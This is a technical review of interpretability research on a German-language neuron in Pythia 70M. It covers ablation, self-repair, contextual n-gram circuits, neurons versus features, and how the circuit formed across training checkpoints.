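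All these tests used text from the European Parliament, and most compared German only with English. The choice of comparison text limits what a probe can establish. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of searching for a neuron that detects politicians. If the data contain only the names of politicians and of other people, the probe may find a neuron for political content in general. With random tokens in place of the other people's names, it may find a neuron for people.

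For L3N669, the English passages control for subject matter but not for other languages. Removing a neuron that responds to any language except English could also raise the loss on German, so neither the ablation nor the probe rules out that L3N669 is such a neuron. Arora and colleagues list a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B whose description mentions "French or German phrases", which could also do well in a test that compares German only with English.

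Direct logit attribution makes this alternative less likely, since the neuron boosts frequent German words in particular. But a neuron for several languages might boost frequent words in all of them, and Quirke and colleagues did not examine French or Dutch tokens. The proceedings also exist in other languages, so researchers could run the same probe and ablation on speeches in Dutch or Danish, which are closer to German than English is.

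Testing the neuron on German from outside the parliament would show whether it responds to novels, recipes and chat as strongly as it does to speeches. The existing tests cannot distinguish a neuron for formal German from one for all German. Testing it on English passages about Germany would help show whether it responds to the language or to topics associated with it.

Later research shows that language and culture can be separated. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports experiments that set different groups of neurons to zero in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the neurons specific to a culture but not to a language harmed the model's performance on text from that culture about 76% as much as removing all the culture-specific neurons. Removing randomly chosen neurons had a negligible effect. A neuron that appears to detect a language may therefore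 be partly detecting the subjects its speakers write about, unless the test text separates the two.

In larger models, "German" may not correspond to any single neuron. When Arora and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B produce antonyms in several languages, they found many language-specific neurons spread through the model, none of which controlled the output language alone. Some may handle narrower functions, such as one part of speech in one language. The label "German" is easier to defend in Pythia 70M, where one neuron distinguishes German from English well and has a large effect, but the evidence supports "active on parliamentary German and not on parliamentary English" more firmly than "German".

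### Whether later layers compensate

An ablation measures how well a model performs without a part, which can differ from how much the part contributes when it is present. McGrath and colleagues found a large difference in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They tested it on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. When they replaced an attention layer's output with its output on another prompt, a later attention layer often contributed more to the right answer than before. They named this the hydra effect, after the mythical creature that grows new heads when it loses one.

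They also found that some late feed-forward layers normally lower the logit of the model's preferred token, and lower it less when an earlier layer no longer promotes that token. The two responses were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit. In an ablation, a layer that contributed 1 logit would then appear to contribute only 0.3. The model compensated in this way even though DeepMind had trained it without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of the network during training. An earlier study had suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout.

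Rushing and Nanda looked for the same behaviour, which they call self-repair, on ordinary text from the Pile. They ablated single attention heads in several models, including Pythia versions with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The models partly compensated for the loss of many heads in the later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes later components overcorrected, and the prediction was better than before the ablation.

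Part of the repair needed no response from any later layer. Removing a head's output often makes the residual stream smaller, and the final rescaling then enlarges everything that remains, including other contributions to the right token. As a rough guide, Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. On the tokens where one head in Pythia 160M had its largest direct effect, zero ablation led to this enlargement in all cases, mean ablation in 98.75% and substituting the head's output from unrelated text in 90.66%. They recommend avoiding zero ablation for this reason.

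Other self-repair comes from later parts that normally cancel some of the ablated part's effect. If an early part adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the early part also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Attention heads can do this too. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of GPT-2 Small's self-repair in a name-prediction task to two heads that lower the logits of names the model is already likely to predict.

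Quirke and colleagues do not report a test for self-repair, but their measurement of the indirect effect provides some evidence about it. In that measurement, the neuron contributes normally and only the later layers behave as if it were ablated. The loss on German text rose considerably, whereas it should tend to fall if the later layers mainly compensated for the missing signal. On average, then, layers 4 and 5 added to the damage, an effect Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage. Some later neurons may still compensate while others do more harm, since the indirect effect combines all their responses.

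Model size could affect how well the network compensates for a removed component. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared six Pythia models on the task of picking the right one of two names. They removed attention heads that together contributed 0.5 logits to the right name's lead. The rest of the network made up for all of this in the 410-million-parameter model, but about 0.38 of the 0.5 remained missing in the 12-billion-parameter model. The study did not include Pythia 70M, though its results might suggest that such a small model would repair itself especially well. However, the removed heads retrieve a name from the prompt, which is a very different function from indicating a language, and only two layers come after L3N669.

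Ahmad and colleagues dispute that later parts react to an ablation at all. They argue that these parts respond to the ablated neuron in the same way before and after the intervention. Within the normal range of activations, they describe a later part's contribution to the right answer as

contribution = c + kλ

where λ is the dose and c and k are constants for that part. Suppose c is 0.2 and k is −0.3. In the intact model, where λ is 1, the part works against the right answer with a contribution of −0.1. At a dose of −1 its contribution is 0.5. It seems to have come to the rescue, although it has followed the same rule throughout. Ahmad and colleagues call a part with a negative k a counterweight and one with a positive k a relay.

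They tested this on true-or-false questions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of the 81 later parts that the ablated neurons could influence, 68 responded measurably to the dose, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between, with a typical error of 9% of each part's range. Rushing and Nanda had thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation. The newer result challenges that view, but it comes mainly from one task, and the researchers tested only parts whose output weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth and falsehood.

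On this account, the later neurons in Pythia 70M that complete German fragments would be relays, because they help less when the German signal disappears. If any of the other neurons are counterweights, the ablation would look less harmful than the loss of the German signal alone. Researchers could find out whether there are any counterweights by fixing L3N669 at several activations between its English and German averages and recording how each neuron in layers 4 and 5 responds.

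## German fragments completed only when the neuron is active

Pythia's tokenizer tends to split long German words, so much of predicting German text is finishing words that have already begun. In an invented example, the tokenizer splits "Parlament" into "Par", "lam" and "ent". After "Par" and "lam", the next token is almost certain to be "ent", at least in a German text. A model that has learned this three-token sequence, or trigram, can give "ent" a high probability without using the rest of the sentence.

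Quirke and colleagues found German trigrams that Pythia 70M completes well only when L3N669 is active, and they call such sequences contextual n-grams.

### Selecting the 189 trigrams

Quirke and colleagues built their set of trigrams in stages:

1. They fixed L3N669 at its English average and looked for places in German text where this raised the loss sharply through the indirect effect, by way of layers 4 and 5.
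2. They kept a candidate only if the total rise in loss was large, the intact model's loss was low, and the indirect effect was larger than the direct one.
3. They put each candidate trigram after 20 tokens drawn at random from the 100 most frequent German tokens, and tested the model on these artificial prompts.
4. They discarded the candidates that failed this test, which left 189 trigrams.

Requiring a low loss in the intact model excludes tokens that the model can't predict anyway. Comparing the two effects excludes tokens that depend mostly on the neuron's direct boost to frequent German words.

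The random prompts also prevent the model from predicting the end of "Parlament" from the topic or from a word earlier in the sentence, as it might in a real speech. They are random strings of common German tokens, which have no topic or grammar but still indicate the language. If the model gets the last token right after such a string, it must be relying on the tokens just before it and on the fact that the text looks German.

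This test does not show that the model needs both preceding tokens, since "lam" alone might be enough to predict "ent". Replacing the first token of each trigram would show whether the model needs it. A second test could put the same trigrams after 20 common English tokens. L3N669 should then be mostly inactive without any intervention, so the model should complete the trigrams less well. Quirke and colleagues report neither test. They also do not list the trigrams in their paper, so readers cannot tell from it how many are pieces of a single word and how many span several, but they published their data and code on GitHub.

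### How much the loss rises

In the fully trained model, ablating L3N669 more than doubles the loss on the trigrams, while it raises the loss on German text in general by more than 10%.

These percentages may exaggerate the difference, because only trigrams with a low loss were selected. Suppose the normal loss is 3.0 on ordinary German text and 0.3 on a trigram. A 10% rise in the first and a 100% rise in the second each add 0.3 and reduce the probability of the correct token by about 26%. If the trigram's normal loss is 1.0 instead, doubling it reduces the probability from 0.37 to 0.14, a drop of 63%.

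The model may still be able to complete a trigram after its loss doubles. If the loss rises from 0.5 to 1.0, the right token's probability falls from 0.61 to 0.37, which is still very high for one token among about 50,000. "Only when the neuron is active" is therefore too strong if it means that the completion disappears entirely without the neuron. Some of the model's knowledge of these trigrams may not depend on L3N669.

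Quirke and colleagues' other main result is that the rise in loss on the trigrams comes from the indirect effect, but the selection rules affect this result too, because they had already excluded every candidate for which the direct effect was larger. The more informative findings are that trigrams meeting all these conditions exist and that the model still depends on the neuron in random prompts.

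Quirke and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked n-grams for which the neuron matters, and they make no claim about German n-grams in general. They don't report how many trigrams they searched, so we can't tell whether the 189 are a large or a tiny share. Running the same ablation on an unselected sample, such as the 1,000 most frequent trigrams in the German proceedings, would give an estimate of that share. Quirke and colleagues are confident that helping to complete n-grams is an important function of the neuron, but they do not know whether it has others.

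### A toy neuron that needs three inputs

A neuron in layer 4 could complete "Parlament" by combining three pieces of information at the token "lam". The residual stream there contains the embedding of "lam" and the German signal added by L3N669. An attention head in an earlier layer may also have copied information about "Par" from the previous position. The layer 4 neuron can respond to all three, and its output weights can raise the logit of "ent".

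Leaving out the rescaling of the stream, L3N669 contributes this amount to the later neuron's input:

a × (v · w)

Here a is L3N669's activation, v is its vector of output weights, and w is the later neuron's vector of input weights. If v · w is positive, German text raises the later neuron's input.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of the two matching tokens adds 1 to the later neuron's input, and German text adds another 1. For simplicity, let the neuron's activation be the amount by which its input exceeds a threshold of 2.5, or zero if the input is below the threshold. When all three conditions hold, the input is 3 and the activation is 0.5. If any condition is missing, the input is at most 2 and the activation is zero.

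By comparison, a neuron with no German signal and a threshold of 1.5 has an activation of 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 when the two tokens are present, whatever the language.

| Text just read | Activation with German input, threshold 2.5 | Activation without German input, threshold 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both tokens, in German text | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both tokens, in English text | 0 | 0.5 |
| One of the tokens, in German text | 0 | 0 |
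| Both tokens, in German text, with L3N669 ablated | 0 | 0.5 |

The two neurons behave identically on ordinary German text, so they would give the model the same loss there. They differ in other languages, where the German input prevents false matches, which might be why a model would learn to use it. They also differ under ablation, so an experimenter can tell them apart using only German text.

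The completion can also depend only partly on L3N669. For example, if the neuron receives the German input but has a threshold of 1.5, its activation is 1.5 in German and 0.5 in other languages. Ablating L3N669 would then weaken the completion without eliminating it. The published losses are compatible with both partial and all-or-nothing dependence.

### Late-layer neurons or whole layers

The paper's abstract attributes the completions to "late layer neurons" that activate only if the German neuron does. An earlier workshop abstract by Quirke and colleagues used the same phrase and described the German neuron as unlocking the n-grams. To isolate the indirect effect, the experiment replaced the activations of all the later layers together, a total of 4,096 neurons and 16 attention heads in Pythia 70M. The published measurements therefore show that something in layers 4 and 5 uses the German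 signal, but not which neurons or attention heads do.

Quirke and colleagues also note that the contextual n-grams are "not aligned with the neuron basis", meaning that individual n-grams do not correspond to individual neurons. The two statements are compatible if groups of shared neurons complete the trigrams, as superposition would predict. The toy neuron above would then stand for the combined behaviour of a group. The paper does not report how many neurons are in such a group, or how much of the indirect effect passes through attention heads. Researchers could find out by repeating the experiment with only the neurons of layers 4 and 5 replaced, then with smaller and smaller subsets.

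Other research suggests that single neurons may still be useful units when several of them recognise a phrase together. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes to detect particular compound words in layers 1 to 4 of Pythia 1B. Probes on neurons generally had a lower loss than probes on random directions in the same space. If neurons had no special status, both kinds of probe should have done about equally well.

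Some larger models have neurons dedicated to a few tokens. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) counted how many n-grams it took to account for at least 95% of each neuron's activations. In the largest models, one to five single tokens were enough for a substantial share of neurons. This analysis covered only the lower half of each network, while the German completions depend on the last two of Pythia 70M's six layers. Pythia 70M also has far fewer neurons to dedicate to individual phrases.

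### The debate over neurons as units

Interpretability researchers are often unsure which unit to analyse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a shift from neurons towards features, which it defines broadly as any representation in a model that corresponds to a human concept. A feature may be a direction involving many neurons. As with a neuron, researchers should be able to strengthen or suppress a feature and see the related behaviour change.

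Arora and colleagues argue that the field gave up on neurons too early. They say earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders put neurons at a disadvantage by using the feed-forward layer's output instead of the neurons' activations. The individual numbers in that output, like those in the residual stream, have no special status. Using activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method for estimating each neuron's importance then removed the remaining gap with the autoencoders.

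They judged circuits by faithfulness and completeness. Suppose a model must choose between "is" and "are", and the right verb leads by 4 logits in the intact model and by 0 when every neuron is fixed at its average. If the lead is 3.6 when only the neurons outside the circuit are fixed, faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. If the lead is 0.2 when only the neurons in the circuit are fixed, completeness is 0.2/4 = 0.05, where lower is better. The circuit of about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B scored nearly perfectly on both. One could use the same measures to find how many neurons in layers 4 and 5 of Pythia 70M are needed to complete the German trigrams.

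A small circuit can still be hard to understand. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues found 257 important neurons. They selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer, but the other 234 neurons also had high importance scores. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

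Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found evidence on both sides. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but is trained to imitate what a feed-forward layer does to its input. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched 13 published transcoders for features whose input and output weights both closely match those of a single neuron. In late layers, these made up around half of all active features. They also trained transcoders twice from different random starts. In most setups, most of the features that appeared both times were copies of neurons.

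When a layer was replaced with only its most active neurons and a small trained correction, the result predicted the original model's output better than a transcoder did. The transcoder reproduced the layer's own output more accurately, so some of what transcoders learn may have little effect on the model's predictions.

N-grams were the clearest exception. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases and found that, on average, the best neuron for a phrase was more active on a text with the phrase than on one without it about 99% of the time. But the text that activated the neuron most contained the phrase in close to 0% of cases, compared with 75.6% for transcoder features, so the neurons weren't dedicated to the phrases they detected.

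This result fits the remark by Quirke and colleagues that contextual n-grams do not correspond to single neurons. Dedicated neurons may be more common in models with more neurons, since neurons in Gemma 4 26B A4B matched the phrases in 20.1% of cases. That model is a mixture of experts, a design that has many more neurons but uses only some of them for each token.

Transcoder features may not be the right units for n-grams either. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents the phrase features, partly because features that don't match a neuron tend to differ between training runs. A transcoder for Pythia 70M might therefore produce a neat "Parlament" feature even if the model had no such unit. Their main results also come from models with at least 1 billion parameters and a different type of feed-forward layer, so they may not apply to Pythia 70M.

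A third possibility is that the natural units are directions that no single neuron represents. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) argues that two functions can be separate even if every neuron takes part in both. Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 1, and one function uses their sum while the other uses their difference. Setting the first neuron to zero changes both the sum and the difference. But subtracting 2 from each activation gives 1 and −1, which reduces the sum from 4 to 0 and leaves the difference at 2.

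They tested this idea on small recurrent networks (networks that carry a memory from one time step to the next) trained on 11 cognitive tasks. The score measured how well they could disrupt one of two unrelated tasks while sparing the other. In networks with the tanh activation function, removing selected neurons scored 0.00, while removing suitable directions scored up to 0.47. In networks with softplus, removing neurons scored 0.59. Softplus treats large positive and negative values much as Pythia's GELU does, which gives some reason to expect meaningful neurons in Pythia.

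The evidence from language models is less direct. Saha and colleagues separated grammar from meaning in the models' representations of whole sentences, then tested whether each part could be used to find sentences with similar grammar or meaning. They did not measure how removing either part affected next-token prediction.

These results make it plausible that the circuit in Pythia 70M uses a single neuron for German and combinations of shared neurons for the trigrams. If so, the German part would be much easier to study than the part that completes the words.

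### Language features in attribution graphs

The strongest parallels to the German neuron come from attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model processed one prompt. The nodes are the active features, and the connections show how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output. In the toy example, a × (v · w) would be one such connection, but between two neurons instead of two features.

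Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some of the features they found help steer the output language, for example when a prompt asks for the opposite of a word, while others are common to several languages. Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, describes a conceptual space that the model sometimes shares between languages. Claude thus combines a language signal with a representation of what to say, whereas Pythia 70M, on the trigrams, combines its language signal with just the preceding tokens.

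Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, studied this in smaller models that they trained on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. Their main models have 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. They used cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature can help imitate several later layers. Most features in the middle layers were shared between languages, while the early and late layers had more language-specific ones.

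A small set of frequently active features in the final layers used language information from the early layers to help determine the output language. When Harrasse and colleagues suppressed the features for one language and activated those for another, the model's output switched language. Like Lindsey and colleagues, they also saw early features that signalled the output language in specific contexts, but these did not appear consistently in other prompts.

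Quirke and colleagues ablated L3N669 to remove the German signal from German text, but they do not report adding the signal to English text. A further test would set L3N669 to its usual German activation after an English passage, then present the first two tokens of a trigram. This would show whether the neuron's signal is enough for the model to complete the trigram or whether later layers also need other evidence of German.

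Harrasse and colleagues also observed that their tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments, and that layers up to layer 3 reassembled them. Pythia 70M may likewise complete some German words in its early layers. The search for contextual n-grams would have missed these completions, because L3N669 can only influence layers 4 and 5.

The comparison has limits. Harrasse and colleagues found no peak of shared features in the middle layers of a four-layer model with about 68 million parameters, and they suggest that the pattern requires a minimum model size. Pythia 70M is similar in size, has only two more layers and learned mostly from English. Cross-layer transcoders may also misrepresent the model they imitate. Shabalin and Piotrowski found in two such transcoders that the more a feature contributed across layers, the less it resembled any neuron, though they call this result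 preliminary. L3N669 avoids this problem because it is part of the model itself.

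## When each part formed during training

Quirke and colleagues repeated their measurements on checkpoints from throughout Pythia 70M's training. Around checkpoint 10, the model's loss fell rapidly on English, German and almost all of the 189 trigrams, and L3N669 began to separate the two languages. The loss on the trigrams fell only slightly after that.

The neuron itself kept improving for longer. Quirke and colleagues report that the probe's F1 score reached 0.9 by checkpoint 13 and 0.97 by checkpoint 30. If precision and recall were equal, the probe missed about 200 of 2,000 German test values at checkpoint 13 and about 60 at checkpoint 30.

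The model made little use of the neuron at first. Ablating it at checkpoint 20 raised the loss on German text by only 0.4%, compared with over 10% at checkpoint 100. At a loss of 3.0, a 0.4% rise lowers the typical probability of the right token by only about 1%. On the trigrams, ablation barely raised the loss before checkpoint 30. After that, the increase caused by ablation grew gradually until it exceeded the trigrams' normal loss.

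| Checkpoint | Training step | Share of training | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 512 | 0.4% | Rapid fall in loss on English, German and the trigrams; L3N669 starts to form |
| 13 | 3,000 | 2% | L3N669 has an F1 of 0.9 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 7% | Ablating L3N669 raises the loss on German text by 0.4% |
| 30 | 20,000 | 14% | L3N669 has an F1 of 0.97; the trigrams begin to depend on it |
| 100 | 90,000 | 63% | Ablating L3N669 raises the loss on German text by over 10% |
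| 153 | 143,000 | 100% | Ablating L3N669 more than doubles the loss on the trigrams |

### Converting checkpoint numbers to training steps

The training steps in this table, like the earlier conversion, assume that the checkpoint numbers are positions in the list of 154 checkpoints, counted from 0. They cannot be training steps, because EleutherAI did not save the model at steps 10, 13, 20, 30 or 100. Quirke and colleagues used the software library TransformerLens, which can load a checkpoint by its index or its step, according to its documentation page, *transformer_lens.loading_from_pretrained module*. The library is written in Python, where lists start at 0, so checkpoint 10 would be step 512.

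Checkpoint 10 is probably step 512, which is in the middle of the learning-rate warm-up. Quirke and colleagues write that the early fall in loss coincided with the warm-up, which ended at step 1,430. If the checkpoint numbers were thousands of steps, checkpoint 10 would be step 10,000, which is much too late to fit that description.

At about this time, the larger Pythia 1B also learned subject–verb agreement (the rule behind "the dogs bark" and "the dog barks"). Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) found in *Crosscoding Through Time* that its accuracy on this rule rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, or roughly steps 64 to 2,000.

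The conversion from checkpoint numbers to training steps is an inference. If Quirke and colleagues counted checkpoints from 1, checkpoint 10 would be step 256 and each later checkpoint in the table would be 1,000 steps earlier. The order of events would stay the same.

### What existed early and what came late

By about step 3,000, the model had a neuron that separated German from English well, and it could complete the trigrams. The completions came to depend on the neuron later. Quirke and colleagues describe the two parts as functioning independently at first. The neuron helped partly by boosting frequent German tokens, and the trigram components boosted the right endings without needing the German signal.

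The toy neuron that completes "Parlament" shows how such a dependence could grow without changing the loss on German text. The two matching tokens together add 2 to the neuron's input. During training, the German signal could also start to add to the input while the neuron's threshold rises by the same amount.

| Input from the German signal | Threshold | Activation on German text | Activation with L3N669 ablated |
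|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The completion works equally well in every row, but it relies increasingly on L3N669, which only an ablation reveals. The numbers are invented, and they don't explain why training would move the weights in this direction.

The late change may also have involved L3N669 itself. The neuron contributes a × (v · w) to a later neuron's input, where a is its activation and v and w are weights. The F1 score measures how well a threshold on a separates the two languages, so it would stay the same if every activation became ten times larger. A neuron with an F1 of 0.9 could therefore have such small activations that removing it hardly matters. The effect of ablation could then increase because the activations grew, because v or w changed, or both.

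Quirke and colleagues tracked the neuron's direct boost to German tokens through training, but they calculated it from the weights alone, without the size of the activations. Measuring the average difference between the neuron's activations on German and English text at each checkpoint, along with v · w for the neurons in layers 4 and 5, would help distinguish between the possibilities. The current evidence shows that the neuron carried information about the language early, but not that its signal was already strong.

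The neuron reached an F1 of 0.97 at about the same time as the trigrams began to depend on it, which may be significant. While the neuron was still inactive on many German tokens, a completion that required it would often have failed. Using its signal in later layers might therefore have helped little until the signal became reliable. Quirke and colleagues do not test this, and the timing could be a coincidence.

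### From "hierarchical feature" to "second-order circuit"

Quirke and colleagues call the combination a second-order circuit because it is built from circuits that already existed. One detects German and ends in L3N669, and the others complete n-grams. The term describes how the circuit formed, so examining the final model cannot establish whether a circuit is second-order. A model that learned the German signal and the completions together from the start might look the same.

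In their earlier abstract for the workshop Attributing Model Behavior at Scale, Quirke and colleagues used the name "hierarchical feature" instead, and wrote that both the contextual n-grams and the German neuron formed gradually. In the full paper's abstract, they make this claim only about the contextual n-gram circuit, and in its main text they write that the model mostly learned the neuron in the rapid early transition. Both descriptions have some support, since most of the neuron's improvement came early but its F1 kept rising until checkpoint 30.

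The paper defines "second-order circuit" in two slightly different ways. In the results, it is a circuit made of pre-existing components. In the discussion, it must also form gradually instead of in a phase transition. The second definition rules out second-order circuits that form suddenly. The first is more useful because it leaves open whether they can, which researchers could investigate in other models.

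### Sudden and gradual on different time scales

A chart that plots training by checkpoint number stretches out the early steps, because the early checkpoints are closer together. The first 512 steps take up about 7% of the chart's width, although they make up only 0.4% of training.

The table shows how much this matters by comparing the early learning with the period between checkpoints 20 and 100, when the increase in loss on German text from ablating L3N669 grew from 0.4% to over 10%. It assumes that the early learning took place between checkpoints 9 and 11, which is a rough choice because Quirke and colleagues say only that it happened around checkpoint 10.

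| Horizontal axis | Length of the early learning | Length of the later rise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint number | 2 | 80 | 40 |
| Training step | 744 | 80,000 | 108 |
| Doublings of the step number | 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

Plotting by checkpoint number makes the contrast between sudden and gradual learning look smaller than it is in training steps. On a logarithmic axis, where each doubling of the step count takes up the same width, the contrast mostly disappears, because the later rise is only 1.6 times as long as the early learning.

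A linear axis of training steps is a natural way to show how much text and how many weight updates a change required. A logarithmic axis makes sense if learning generally slows during training, because it then compares each change with the pace of learning at the time. The order of events does not depend on the axis, so the claim that the dependence came after its components is more secure than the claim that it formed gradually.

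The two checkpoints between step 512 and step 3,000 are too few to show whether the neuron's F1 rose smoothly or jumped. A similar problem arose with the larger Pythia-160M, which for a while early in training did worse than chance at picking the right one of two names. The released checkpoints were too far apart to show this properly, so the model was retrained and saved every 50 steps. *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, the model card for the new run, reports that performance was lowest at step 2,850.

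More frequent checkpoints could also show the order in which Pythia 70M learned individual tokens and trigrams. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) found that models follow n-grams of increasing length during training. The study included six training runs for each of three architectures, including Pythia's, so this order is probably not specific to a single run. L3N669's boost to frequent German tokens might therefore have become useful before the model learned the trigrams, even though both appear around checkpoint 10.

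*Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* reports that the loss on individual examples can rise or fall suddenly even while the average loss over a collection of text declines smoothly. Similarly, each of the 189 trigrams might have come to depend on the German neuron suddenly but at a different time, which would make the average change look gradual. This would fit the quantization model, the theory that gradual learning consists of many small jumps.

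Quirke and colleagues plot the median loss across trigrams and the interquartile range. The median loss under ablation could rise gradually even if each trigram's loss jumped suddenly, because the trigrams differ in their losses. If they all jumped from the same low loss to the same high one, the median would stay low until half of them had jumped and then jump too. Plotting a separate curve for each trigram would show whether the individual changes were sudden or gradual.

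### How selection could produce a gradual rise

Quirke and colleagues chose the trigrams for their strong dependence on L3N669, which could account for part of the rise. Suppose that each trigram's dependence on the neuron changed at random throughout training, with increases and decreases equally likely. The average over all trigrams would stay level. But the trigrams with the highest dependence at the end would be those whose dependence had increased more often than it decreased, so their average would rise steadily. If that average ended at 100%, it would be about 25% a quarter of the way through training and 50% halfway.

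The measured rise does not quite match this pattern. Checkpoint 30 is 14% of the way through training, so random changes of a constant size should have produced at least 14% of the total rise by then, but Quirke and colleagues call the rise before checkpoint 30 negligible. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the changes could have been larger later in training.

The results on ordinary German text are stronger evidence. Ablating L3N669 increased the loss on this text at least 25 times as much at checkpoint 100 as at checkpoint 20. Quirke and colleagues did not select the text for its dependence on the neuron, so random increases and decreases would mostly have cancelled out. The model as a whole clearly came to rely more on the neuron for predicting German.

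This answers only part of the objection. The increase in loss on ordinary text when the neuron is ablated includes the neuron's direct effect, which does not involve the trigram circuits, so part of the 25-fold growth could come from a stronger boost to frequent German words. Quirke and colleagues also tracked the indirect effect on ordinary text during training, and it became large too. But the indirect effect includes everything layers 4 and 5 do with the neuron's signal, and completing n-grams may be only part of that.

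The researchers also chose L3N669 for its large effect, so its history may not be typical of neurons that detect a language. That makes it harder to generalize about how such circuits form, though it doesn't cast doubt on what happened to L3N669 itself.

The trigrams' normal loss hardly improved after the early transition, and the way Quirke and colleagues selected the trigrams does not easily explain this. They kept only trigrams with a low loss in the intact model. If they applied this rule to the final model, it would have favoured trigrams whose loss had fallen during training and so exaggerated any improvement, which makes the lack of improvement more surprising than it would be in a random sample.

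A better test would select trigrams by their dependence at a checkpoint in the middle of training, such as checkpoint 60, and follow them to the end. Their average dependence would stay about level if each trigram's dependence changed only at random, but keep rising if the model was steadily connecting trigrams to the neuron. Researchers could also repeat the study on other training runs. According to *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), Pythia 70M now has ten public runs with different random starts. Researchers would have to search for a German neuron in each run, because neuron 669 would probably do something else.

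### Following features across checkpoints

Later studies of Pythia's training have mostly followed sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. Features are harder to follow because, unlike neurons, they don't keep the same number throughout training. If two autoencoders are trained on different checkpoints, feature 40 in one has no particular relation to feature 40 in the other.

One solution is to match similar features after training the autoencoders. The project *sparse features through time* did this successfully for checkpoints of Pythia 70M and found that simpler features appeared early and more complex ones later. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) instead started each autoencoder from the weights of the one for the previous checkpoint, using Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. This keeps each feature's number the same across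 checkpoints, but it could also make features seem more stable than they are.

Bayazit and colleagues used crosscoders, which learn one list of features for several checkpoints at once. For two checkpoints, a crosscoder takes the activations x₁ and x₂ that they produce on the same token and computes

f = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + b)

where f is the list of feature activations and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The crosscoder then uses f to reconstruct the activations of each checkpoint separately:

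x₁ ≈ D₁f + d₁

x₂ ≈ D₂f + d₂

The crosscoder learns the matrices E and D and the constants b and d, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive. Because both reconstructions use the same f, a feature has the same number at both checkpoints. A feature whose weights in D₁ are close to zero is largely absent from the first checkpoint.

A feature can be present without mattering to a task, just as L3N669 had a high F1 before its removal cost much. To take account of this, Bayazit and colleagues estimated how much removing each feature would harm the model's choice of the right verb form. If the effect is I₁ at the first checkpoint and I₂ at the second, the later checkpoint's share is

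|I₂| / (|I₁| + |I₂|)

Ablating L3N669 increases loss on German text by 0.4% at checkpoint 20 and 10% at checkpoint 100, so the same formula gives 10/10.4, or 0.96. The score compares a feature's importance across checkpoints but does not measure how large its effect is. Bayazit and colleagues therefore applied it to the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint.

In Pythia 1B, the features important for agreement kept changing after the model's accuracy had levelled off. Bayazit and colleagues compared checkpoints at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, and accuracy was stable between the last two. A feature for the word fragment "-ans", as in "vans", had more than half of its total effect at 1 billion tokens and 15% at 286 billion. A feature that detects prepositions had 99% of its total effect at 286 billion.

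*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) found a similar change in how components connect in Pythia 1B, and it is the closest parallel to the German circuit. The model learned subject-verb agreement early, relying mainly on one attention head in layer 15 to carry information about whether the subject was singular or plural. Later in training, a head in layer 13 took over this role. The study ranked neurons by importance at each checkpoint and measured which head the top 32 were connected to. As the layer 13 head became more important, neurons in earlier layers began to send information through both heads. The circuit also came to include fewer neurons that respond to the subject.

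In the agreement circuit, a new route replaced an old one, while predictions of the German trigrams came to depend on a signal they had not needed before. Both cases show that a model can keep changing how it does a task long after it has learned to do it.

Most features seem to form early in training. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) also used crosscoders in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* and found that most features begin to form around the same point, while more complex ones emerge later. They connect this to earlier evidence that models learn statistics of the text before they learn features. The early appearance of L3N669 fits this pattern.

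*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) estimates that features in Pythia 160M and 410M appeared, disappeared and reorganised about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. The gradual rise in Pythia 70M's dependence on L3N669 took about 108 times as many steps as the early learning. If Pythia 70M slowed down by a similar factor, only about 2.7 times as much feature change would have happened during that rise as during the early learning. The comparison is rough because it combines different models and measures, and because the study used only seven checkpoints, with just steps 0 and 1,000 in the first 1%.

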